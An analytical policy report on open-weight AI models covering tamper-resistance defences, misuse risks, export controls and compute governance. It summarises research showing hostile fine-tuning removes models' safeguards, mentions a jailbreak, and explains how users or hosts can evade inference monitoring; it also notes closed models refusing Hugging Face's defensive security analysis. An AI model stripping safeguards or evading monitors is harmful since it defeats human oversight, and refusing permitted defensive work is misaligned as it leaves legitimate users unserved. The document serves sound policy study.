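Since the filters stay behind, researchers have tried to make the weights themselves resist harmful changes. One approach adds training after the model has learned its general abilities. In circuit breaking, for example, developers train the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material while leaving other material alone. The knowledge may still be there, however, and further training can bring it back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods of this kind struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps (rounds of adjustments to the parameters) of hostile fine-tuning.

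Claims about such defences are difficult to compare, because each team has chosen its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. The University of Waterloo, whose engineers built the tool with the research group FAR.AI, announced in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) that the safeguards of all 21 could be defeated. This is a strong result against current defences, but it does not mean that all 21 were equally easy to alter, or that every altered model was capable enough to do serious damage.

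Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary data. For others, the researchers removed text about biology that could also be useful for weapons. Software first checked every document against a list of relevant terms, and more than 90% passed. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every document that failed. In another, a small language model reviewed some of the documents that failed and put back those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

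The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subjects and showed no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times better than the defences added after training. Filtering probably lasts longer because an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of reviving what it already knows.

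The experiment has important limits:

- The models were small and deliberately undertrained. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the four-choice biology questions, where guessing would give a quarter.
- The questions tested harmless knowledge related to biological threats, which is only a proxy for the ability to cause harm.
- A filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who combined supplied information with fine-tuning.
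- An attack with 300 million tokens is large by the standards of this research but only about 0.05% of what the models were trained on. An attacker with more data and money might go further.

Later evidence on data filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, conclude in their 2026 review that filtering works best when developers remove a whole area of science or engineering. It has been less effective at preventing general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, or at removing narrow scientific topics. One study of gpt-oss found its filtering ineffective. OpenAI did report that versions of gpt-oss it had fine-tuned to be harmful stayed below its threshold for high capability, but the model may have been too weak to reach that threshold even without filtering.

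Filtering is especially difficult for hacking, since defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It is also unclear whether larger models can work out missing facts from harmless text, or how well filters handle the many languages on the internet. Developers may discover a mistake only after a long and expensive training run. Filtering also does not affect models already in circulation, so it protects the public only to the extent that future models are better than existing ones and their developers choose to filter.

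Bengio and colleagues reach similar conclusions in the *International AI Safety Report*. Their claim that filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added later comes from *Deep Ignorance*, so it is not independent confirmation. They also identify a major gap in the evidence on how well technical defences work in the real world, partly because the robustness of a safeguard is still hard to test.

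In their report, Bengio and colleagues say that open-weight releases let poorer research groups study advanced models and adapt them to neglected languages, and that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. But they argue that developers should evaluate the risks before releasing weights, including what the model can do after somebody has fine-tuned it and removed its protections. One way is to estimate marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one. Published models stay available, so each release becomes part of the baseline developers use to judge the next.

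## What misuse does each tier make possible?

The best-documented misuse of open-weight models is making sexual imagery, using image models that run on ordinary computers and even phones. Small text models can also write scams and propaganda in bulk, though criminals seldom lack text. Models that need a data centre could help with hacking and perhaps with biological weapons, but it is less clear how much they add to what attackers can already do.

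### Marginal risk

A criminal who uses an open-weight model might have managed just as well with a closed model, a search engine or Photoshop. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), therefore focuses on marginal risk, which is how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or existing technologies.

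Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this question into a test with six steps:

1. Identify the attacker, their resources and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Show what open models add to the risk despite those defences.
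5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of threats ranging from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those six did not show that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for security flaws in software and considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent.

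The test does not compare risks with benefits, so it cannot show whether a developer should release a model. Its results also go out of date as models improve, which matters more for hacking than for images.

### Capability, volume and freedom from detection

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to be good enough for the task and to produce enough output. They also need to avoid detection by anyone who could stop them. Data centres, personal computers and phones meet these needs to different degrees.

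| | Capability | Volume | Freedom from detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-scale model through a host | The best of any open-weight model | As much as the customer can pay for | Low, because the host can read prompts and close accounts |
| Cloud-scale model on rented servers | The same | High, at tens of dollars an hour | Fairly high, because the cloud company knows the customer but normally not the prompts |
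| Consumer-tier model on a personal computer | Enough for persuasive text, cloned voices and fake images | Tens of thousands of messages a day | High until the user sends something to a victim or a website |
| Edge-tier model on a phone | Enough for short messages and some images | Thousands of messages a day | The same as on a personal computer |

One gaming card generating 100 tokens per second produces 8.64 million tokens in a day (100 × 60 × 60 × 24), or about 29,000 messages of 300 tokens each. At the power draw and American electricity price given earlier, that costs about a dollar. If the card generates many messages at once, it can reach the 1,683 tokens per second that Knoop and Holtmann measured, or about 485,000 messages a day. A phone that could sustain 38 tokens per second without overheating would generate about 11,000 messages a day.

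At $0.30 per million tokens, a host would charge $2.59 for the same 8.64 million tokens, so local hardware saves a spammer little money. Its advantage is that no host can notice 29,000 similar messages and close the account.

### "Small models, big threats"

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure what small models could do for criminals. Puri, who works at the American research organisation RAND, argues that governments concentrate too much on models that need a lot of computing power. The paper covers models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, roughly the consumer and edge tiers.

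Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that scored above a given threshold and found the size that separated the smallest quarter of them from the rest. For a threshold of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The paper's web sources date from May 2025 or earlier, so the fall happened well before the current generation of models.

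A score of 35% was modest even then, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. The method may exaggerate the fall, because the dividing line moves down if many people upload altered copies of small models, even when nobody has made a better small model. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models for these tests. Still, the direction of the change fits the other evidence that small models are improving quickly.

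Puri cites several experiments by other researchers as evidence that small models can deceive people. In one, open models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised fake faces and synthetic speech only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

Puri then estimated the computing power needed for four harmful campaigns, each based on real events. The table gives the output Puri assumed, and the last column applies the rate of 100 tokens per second to those assumptions.

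| Campaign | Real example | Assumed output | What one machine would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails to a company's staff | The theft of more than $46 million from Ubiquiti, a network equipment maker, in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 texts of 100 to 500 tokens | Write for between 42 minutes and 35 hours |
| Political posts from fake accounts | 13,000 Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens | Write for between 7 and 28 hours |
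| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude, an app released in 2019 that made nude images from photographs of clothed people | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days | Make an image every 29 to 115 seconds |
| Phone calls in a cloned voice | Scams that imitate a relative in trouble | A spoken reply of 10 to 30 tokens within two seconds | Write for 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and process the speech in the remaining time |

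To estimate the hardware, Puri measured the work of generating text, images and speech on a V100, a data-centre accelerator from 2017. Puri then ran a simulation that combined these measurements many times, choosing model size, message length and duration at random. Puri widened the resulting ranges tenfold at each end to allow for work the simulation had missed and for more efficient software.

A single V100 or an M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers, could handle much of the range of estimates for every campaign. Ten V100s would be enough even for the highest estimates, and Puri says they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. Neither chip was subject to American export controls.

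Puri also claims that five legitimate uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures, each need more computing power than any of the campaigns. If so, a hardware limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop ordinary work. The claim is doubtful for some of the five. At two operations per parameter for each token, even the smallest version of the Twitter campaign takes about 10,000 trillion operations, while Puri gives no more than 100 trillion for a day of transcribing calls at a call centre. Predicting protein structures does support the argument, since it takes at least 100,000 trillion.

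The simulation covers producing text, images and speech, but not whether a campaign would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, and assumes that the phisher already controls the company email accounts. The people behind the Ubiquiti theft and the Brexit posts managed without today's language models. By the marginal-risk test, the simulation shows that a small model could replace some of their labour, but not that it would make new crimes possible.

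### Accounts, distribution and money

Writing is often a small part of a text-based campaign. One gaming card could produce all 65,000 Brexit posts in less than a day, but it could not supply the 13,000 accounts. Bommasani and colleagues argue that spreading disinformation is harder than generating it, and that social media platforms are therefore better targets for policy than models. They make a similar point about phishing, where the damage usually comes from the malware attached to an email rather than from its wording. Spam filters and browsers block many attacks, whether a person or a model wrote the text. Thieves also need bank accounts that can receive the money, and time to move it before anyone reverses the payment.

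This argument is weaker for scams that depend on long conversations. A fraudster who poses as a romantic partner may have to answer a victim every day for weeks, which limits how many victims one person can handle. With a model writing the replies, the same person can handle many more. The model also helps fraudsters who write badly in the victim's language. A closed model can do the same work, so the marginal risk of an open one depends on how often providers of closed models notice the fraud and stop it.

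Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether cloned voices made phone scams more effective or allowed criminals to run more of them. Closed voice services deter some misuse because they can ask for a credit card and trace a recording to the customer who made it, while a voice model run locally leaves no such record.

### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

People made fake nude images with Photoshop long before open image models existed, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000 with older AI methods. Kapoor and colleagues still find that open image models add considerable risk. People can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, others need little skill to use it. Closed image services can refuse such requests, but people can easily get round an open model's safeguards. Many image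 models run on a MacBook or an iPhone, so people can misuse them without a hosting service.

Many teenagers are already victims of fake sexual imagery. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* on surveys in which one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had made deepfake nudes of them. In another American survey, 13% of victims of sexual extortion said the blackmailer had used AI to create the material. A British helpline for children received 420 reports of suspected fake sexual imagery in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *hundreds of british under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

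Kale and colleagues describe offenders who fine-tune open image models on child abuse images on their own computers, some of them to create new images of real victims. Makers of "nudifying" apps also build on open models. Removing abuse images from a model's training data may not prevent it from generating such images, because image models can combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained a model on pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses, with no picture showing both, and it could still produce blond people in glasses. American law forbids researchers to generate abuse images even as a test, so they cannot directly measure how well a given model makes them.

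The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Open-source video models became much more widely available that year, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. About 65% of the videos were in the most extreme legal category (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026).

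According to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), the charity found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 14% rise implies a total of about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of still images seems to have fallen sharply in 2025 before rising again. The counts also depend on where the charity's analysts search and what the public reports to them.

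These figures do not distinguish open models from closed ones, and closed services contribute too. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) reports that the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok in January 2026 after an outcry over users who had it sexualise pictures of women and children. A closed model's safety therefore depends on its operator. But X could change Grok for all its users, while nobody can do that to image models on offenders' computers. There is thus good evidence that open models add risk beyond that of closed ones, although nobody knows what share of the images comes from open models.

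### Fraud and malware

The evidence on fraud is much weaker. Puri collects several alarming figures:

- The FBI counted $2.9 billion in losses in 2023 from scams in which criminals impersonate a company's staff or suppliers by email.
- SlashNext, a security company, reported a 1,265% rise in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023.
- A quarter of American adults surveyed by McAfee, another security company, had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had.

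SlashNext and McAfee both sell protection against such attacks. More importantly, none of the figures show which models criminals used, and many of the email scams may not have involved AI at all. Puri makes a plausible forecast that more criminals will turn to local models because companies such as OpenAI close accounts that they link to cyberattacks.

A few malicious programs have used open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, which used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to generate commands to run on infected computers. The commands gathered information and copied documents, which ordinary malware does with fixed code. The model could have run on a gaming PC, but the attackers used it through Hugging Face's API, where a host could have blocked their access. A month later the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's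 gpt-oss-20b through a program for running models locally. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

Both cases show that malware can use an open-weight model, but not that it gains much by doing so. A capable text model takes up many gigabytes, so it is hard to hide on a victim's computer. Attackers are more likely to run it on their own machines and send commands from there.

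### Hacking with cloud-scale models

Long attacks on computer networks need more capable models than phishing does. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated searches for security flaws as low. At the time, they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for such searches, and attackers already had other tools for this. Closed models offered only limited protection, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or a company that wants to fix it.

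Models have improved a great deal since that assessment. In the British tests described earlier, GLM-5.2 did about as well at hacking as closed models four to seven months older. That is better than open models could do in 2024, but the tests did not measure how often criminals use this capability or whether they succeed against companies that actively defend themselves.

A criminal who wanted to run such a model unobserved could rent servers. GLM-5.2 needs about 372 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on eight H100s. Renting them would cost about $384 a day at the $2 an hour per accelerator that Hyperstack charged for its Kimi K3 run. Expert criminals and state hackers may gain little, because they have their own tools and skills. The marginal risk is probably greater from people with moderate skills, who could hand more of the work to the model without a provider monitoring them.

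### Biological weapons

Language models can explain dangerous biology, but much of that information is also in textbooks and on the internet. Bommasani and colleagues add that an attacker would still need laboratory equipment, materials and practical experience. Until recently, most studies tested only whether a model helped people find information or write a plan.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and all had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups, both with access to the internet but only one with access to language models. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless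 virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the result is consistent with anything from a large drop in the success rate to a rise of about 2.6 times.

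Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

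The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have recognised the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

The trial has several limitations:

- The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.
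- Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. They practised separate tasks and did not carry out one continuous project.
- The results apply to novices who had only four hours of training in using language models. A trained biologist might get more from the same models, or might need them less.
- The models were closed ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released by August 2025. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA.

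Hong and colleagues compared language models with the internet, but not open models with closed ones, so their trial covers only half of the marginal-risk question. It is still relevant to open models, because the safety classifiers were switched off and participants could use o3 and GPT-5, which open-weight models had matched on Epoch AI's combined index by April 2026. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much open-weight models from early 2026 might help a novice. It is a poorer guide to small models, which store fewer facts, and to the stronger models that have appeared since. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model, open or closed.

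### What defenders gain

Security teams can use the same models as attackers. Kapoor and colleagues mention language models that improve OSS-Fuzz, a program that feeds unusual inputs to open-source software to expose its flaws. Google uses models in its VirusTotal service to explain what malicious files do. Defenders can connect such tools directly to the systems they protect, which attackers usually cannot do.

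Open weights help with this work because a company can examine stolen passwords or private logs without sending them to an outside provider. The company also avoids the refusals that stopped Hugging Face from analysing an attack with leading closed models. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert argues that defenders would fall behind if American companies could not use the best Chinese models while attackers elsewhere could. He considers this one of the best arguments against restricting open models.

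His argument applies most clearly to a ban on using existing models, because attackers would keep their copies. It is weaker against a decision not to publish a new model, which would keep it from attackers and defenders alike. Closed developers could also give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer requests. Even with equal access, defenders have to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools. That assumption did not hold at Hugging Face, where staff had to use a weaker model after stronger ones refused to help.

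Researchers benefit too, because they need the weights to study how a model works internally. With their own copy, they can also repeat an experiment after a closed developer would have retired the model. Some need a model without filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated how people behave online, including the abusive things they write.

Defensive uses of AI offset much less of the harm from sexual deepfakes. AI can help a platform recognise and remove an image, but only after somebody has made and shared it.

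## What can governments control when a model runs in a data centre?

Cloud-scale models can help with harder attacks than small models can, but governments have more ways to control how people use them. Anyone who runs one needs scarce chips and a building with a strong power supply, and most users are customers of a company that keeps accounts and logs. A government can regulate the chip makers, the data centres and the companies that host models. These controls restrict how people use a model, but they don't stop people from having a copy, because a government cannot recall the parameter files.

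NVIDIA sells most of the world's advanced accelerators, so restrictions on it can affect data centres in many countries. In November 2026 NVIDIA told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large cluster of chips, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They can't show what the chips are doing, because a climate simulation can use as much power as AI training. They also miss small clusters. A server with eight H100s can run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits and draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as four electric kettles. Malaysia plans to get information directly from operators. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use,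 according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Hosts know more about their customers than chip makers or electricity companies do, because they have customers' payment details and can record the prompts customers send. How useful this is to a government depends on how many people use hosts.

### How much open-weight use passes through hosts?

Nobody seems to have measured this share. The best-known usage data come from OpenRouter, a gateway that passes developers' requests to many different models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. There was a similar rise on Vercel's gateway. These figures show how popular open-weight models are among the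 gateways' customers, but not how much open-weight use happens elsewhere.

OpenRouter has no record of requests that customers send straight to Moonshot or Alibaba. It also doesn't record the use of models on companies' own servers or on personal computers. Its customers can easily compare prices, so they may choose cheap open-weight models more often than other people do.

A rough comparison suggests that hosts produce most of the text generated by open-weight models. In Patil's tests of an older model, two rented H100s produced about 16 million tokens an hour at their busiest, or 385 million a day at that rate. Matching that would take 385 people each generating a million tokens a day at home. The hosted share is probably highest for cloud-scale models, since few people own a server that can run them. Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since Kimi K3 came out (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight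 Diplomacy*), so publishing the weights does not seem to have driven customers away.

Hosted models may account for a smaller share of misuse than of ordinary use, because people who want to avoid detection have the most reason to run a model themselves.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The department cited a possible jailbreak, a way around the models' protections against misuse for hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

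Under this order, a French student in Boston counted as a foreign person, while an American in Paris did not. Payment cards and internet addresses don't prove citizenship. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The Commerce Department had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by 1 July, less than three weeks after making it. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order did lasting damage, because it showed foreign customers that they could lose access to American AI overnight. They add that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at American AI companies from using their employers' models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. That probably overstates the effect, because American export rules do not treat citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, and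 many engineers born abroad are one or the other.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as a response to the order. Z.ai may have timed or advertised it with the order in mind, but it must have trained the model well before then.

If the Commerce Department had tried to restrict GLM-5.2 in the same way, it could have ordered American hosts to stop offering the model, and they could have done so within hours. But Z.ai could not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded, even if it had wanted to obey. Sharma adds that a ban on downloads might not be lawful in the United States, and that Congress has so far restricted only what the government buys and uses. For example, a law passed in December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from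 its systems.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies can rent advanced chips that American rules forbid them to buy. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, can import the chips legally and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send such chips to a company headquartered in China anywhere outside the United States, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The rules on renting these chips were less clear.

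On 16 November BIS released an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. "Interim final" means a rule applies before the public has commented on it. BIS (2026) says the remote access rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the centre provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already in use. If a data centre starts renting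 them to a Chinese company above the limit, whoever holds the chips needs a licence. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The rule can also apply to indirect arrangements, such as when a Singaporean company rents the chips and uses them to train models for a Chinese company or to provide it with models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, are exempt. The exemption does not cover any system that generates new content, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a company that hosts language models cannot rely on it.

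The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use. BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on to forbidden users. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

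Suppliers must find out whether a data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Either way, suppliers have a strong reason to avoid data centres that keep their customers secret.

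These checks can take years to produce results. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China, and asked NVIDIA for records in May 2025. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but American agencies were still investigating in November 2026, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 2026).

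### Does serving a trillion-parameter model come near the threshold?

It does not. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million equals the TPP of about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA cites a similar figure of 750. A newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the threshold.

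The table applies these figures to examples from earlier sections. It assumes that a Chinese company rents all the chips.

| Task | Chips | Total TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 8 H100s | 0.13 million | 1% |
| Hyperstack's run of Kimi K3 | 32 H100s | 0.51 million | 4% |
| Running Kimi K3 on the fewest B200s | 16 B200s | 0.58 million | 5% |
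| Serving Kimi K3 to many users, as Moonshot recommends | 64 B200s | 2.3 million | 19% |
| Fine-tuning every parameter of Kimi K3 | 560 H100s | 8.9 million | 74% |

A company could run 94 copies of the trillion-parameter model without reaching the threshold. It could run five of Moonshot's recommended clusters, but a sixth would exceed the threshold. A large commercial service could therefore need a licence, but a research group or a gang of hackers would stay far below it.

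BIS adds up the computing power that all companies from restricted countries receive at one site, or across sites that work together as one. A small Chinese customer could therefore push a data centre over the limit if the data centre already serves other companies from restricted countries. But a company that rents a few servers from each of several unconnected data centres can stay below the limit.

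The rule is better suited to limiting training. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes text saying the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models on American chips. Training a very large model takes about 10²⁵ operations, which would take 758 H100s almost 13 months at 40% of their top speed. Many developers would want to finish sooner, so they would need more chips and a licence.

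The rule does little about misuse by anyone else. Whether it applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it rents, but not on which model it runs. A Canadian fraudster, for example, can rent the same server without anyone needing a licence.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider does not send the customer any hardware, software or technology. The law firm WilmerHale questions whether existing law allows BIS to impose every part of the new rule, noting that BIS itself had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips over the internet.

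The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Until the bill becomes law, a company that challenges the rule could argue that BIS would not have asked for the power if it already had it. BIS can reply that it is regulating the use of chips, which existing law covers, rather than the rental service. No court seems to have decided the question.

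### Which other measures are technically ready?

Ansari's hardware study uses published research to compare 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. The table gives its ratings for five of them.

| Measure | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Ready now | They cover one provider at a time and miss privately owned servers |
| Software that recognises AI training from a machine's activity | Ready if customers cooperate | Researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work |
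| Identity checks on customers | Nearly ready | Customers can divide their work among several providers |
| Power monitoring | Ready for finding large clusters | It cannot identify AI training on its own |
| Meters built into chips | Needs more research | No working prototype exists |

#### Identity checks by compute providers

A cloud company already has to know who is paying, so it could also check who owns a business customer and what the customer plans to do. Ansari describes a proposal to count how many hours each customer uses AI chips and warn the provider as the total approaches a limit. The provider would not need to look at the customer's data or code.

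Flagging customers by how much computing they use works better for training than for inference. Training a model on 750 H100s for 90 days uses 1.62 million chip-hours, about two thousand times as many as the 768 used by running Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for a day. A limit low enough to catch the smaller job would also flag many universities and ordinary businesses. After an attack, identity checks on all customers could still help police find out who rented the server, unless the attacker used a stolen identity or a provider that did not check.

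#### Duties and liability for hosts

Sharma wrote in September 2026 that the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned the government against broad restrictions on open models. Some of them sell chips or hosting, so they would lose business if customers had fewer models to choose from.

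Such an order would need no new technology, because a host chooses which models it offers and can remove one quickly. It would be harder to enforce against altered versions, because a host that lets customers upload their own models would have to work out whether a renamed file came from a banned model.

An order aimed at Chinese models would also affect a hospital that used one to summarise notes, but would leave an equally capable American model available. If American hosts dropped Kimi, some customers would probably switch to Moonshot's own API. Their prompts would then go to a Chinese company, whose logs would be harder for American investigators to obtain. A narrower law could make hosts liable only if they ignored clear signs of abuse, whichever model the customer used. That would target harmful use more directly, but hosts would have to monitor their customers.

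China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator before they offer an AI service to the public. More than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The regulator can fine or suspend a provider, even if its service uses an open-weight model.

#### Monitoring of inference

Hosts can check prompts and answers, limit how quickly a customer sends requests and close accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the basic technology commercially. Commercial use does not show that the technology is reliable enough for a regulator. For example, a company might use a filter that catches careless users without knowing how well it stops determined ones.

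None of the 20 measures was adequate against a government that runs a model itself and wants to evade control. The measures work best when the host is honest and the user has limited skills. A more capable user can spread requests over many accounts so that no account looks suspicious, and a dishonest host can lie about which model it is running.

One researcher made the ratings, using documents from four companies. A second person rated seven of the measures, gave the same rating for five and differed by one step on the other two. The agreement is reasonable, but the sample is small.

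Monitoring can still work after a customer fine-tunes a model on a host's servers to remove its trained refusals, because the customer can't remove the host's own filters. But the host's software, and sometimes its staff, must read what people write, which could include medical questions or a company's plans. Hosts could reduce the intrusion by having software check each prompt and storing only those it flags, but the software would still make mistakes.

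#### Chips that can attest what they run

In a process called attestation, a chip could report on its own work with a cryptographic signature that outsiders can check. To show which model is running, the report would need to include a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. Even a small change to the parameters produces a different fingerprint, so attestation could confirm that a host was running an approved model but would not detect a banned model that somebody had altered.

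Other proposals would have chips count their operations or stop working without a valid licence. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip could each check the licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but they would be physically exposed.
- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure could watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This would be easier to protect, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.
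- Software could use the activity counters that H100s already have. This would be the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because engineers designed the counters to find faults and not to resist tampering.

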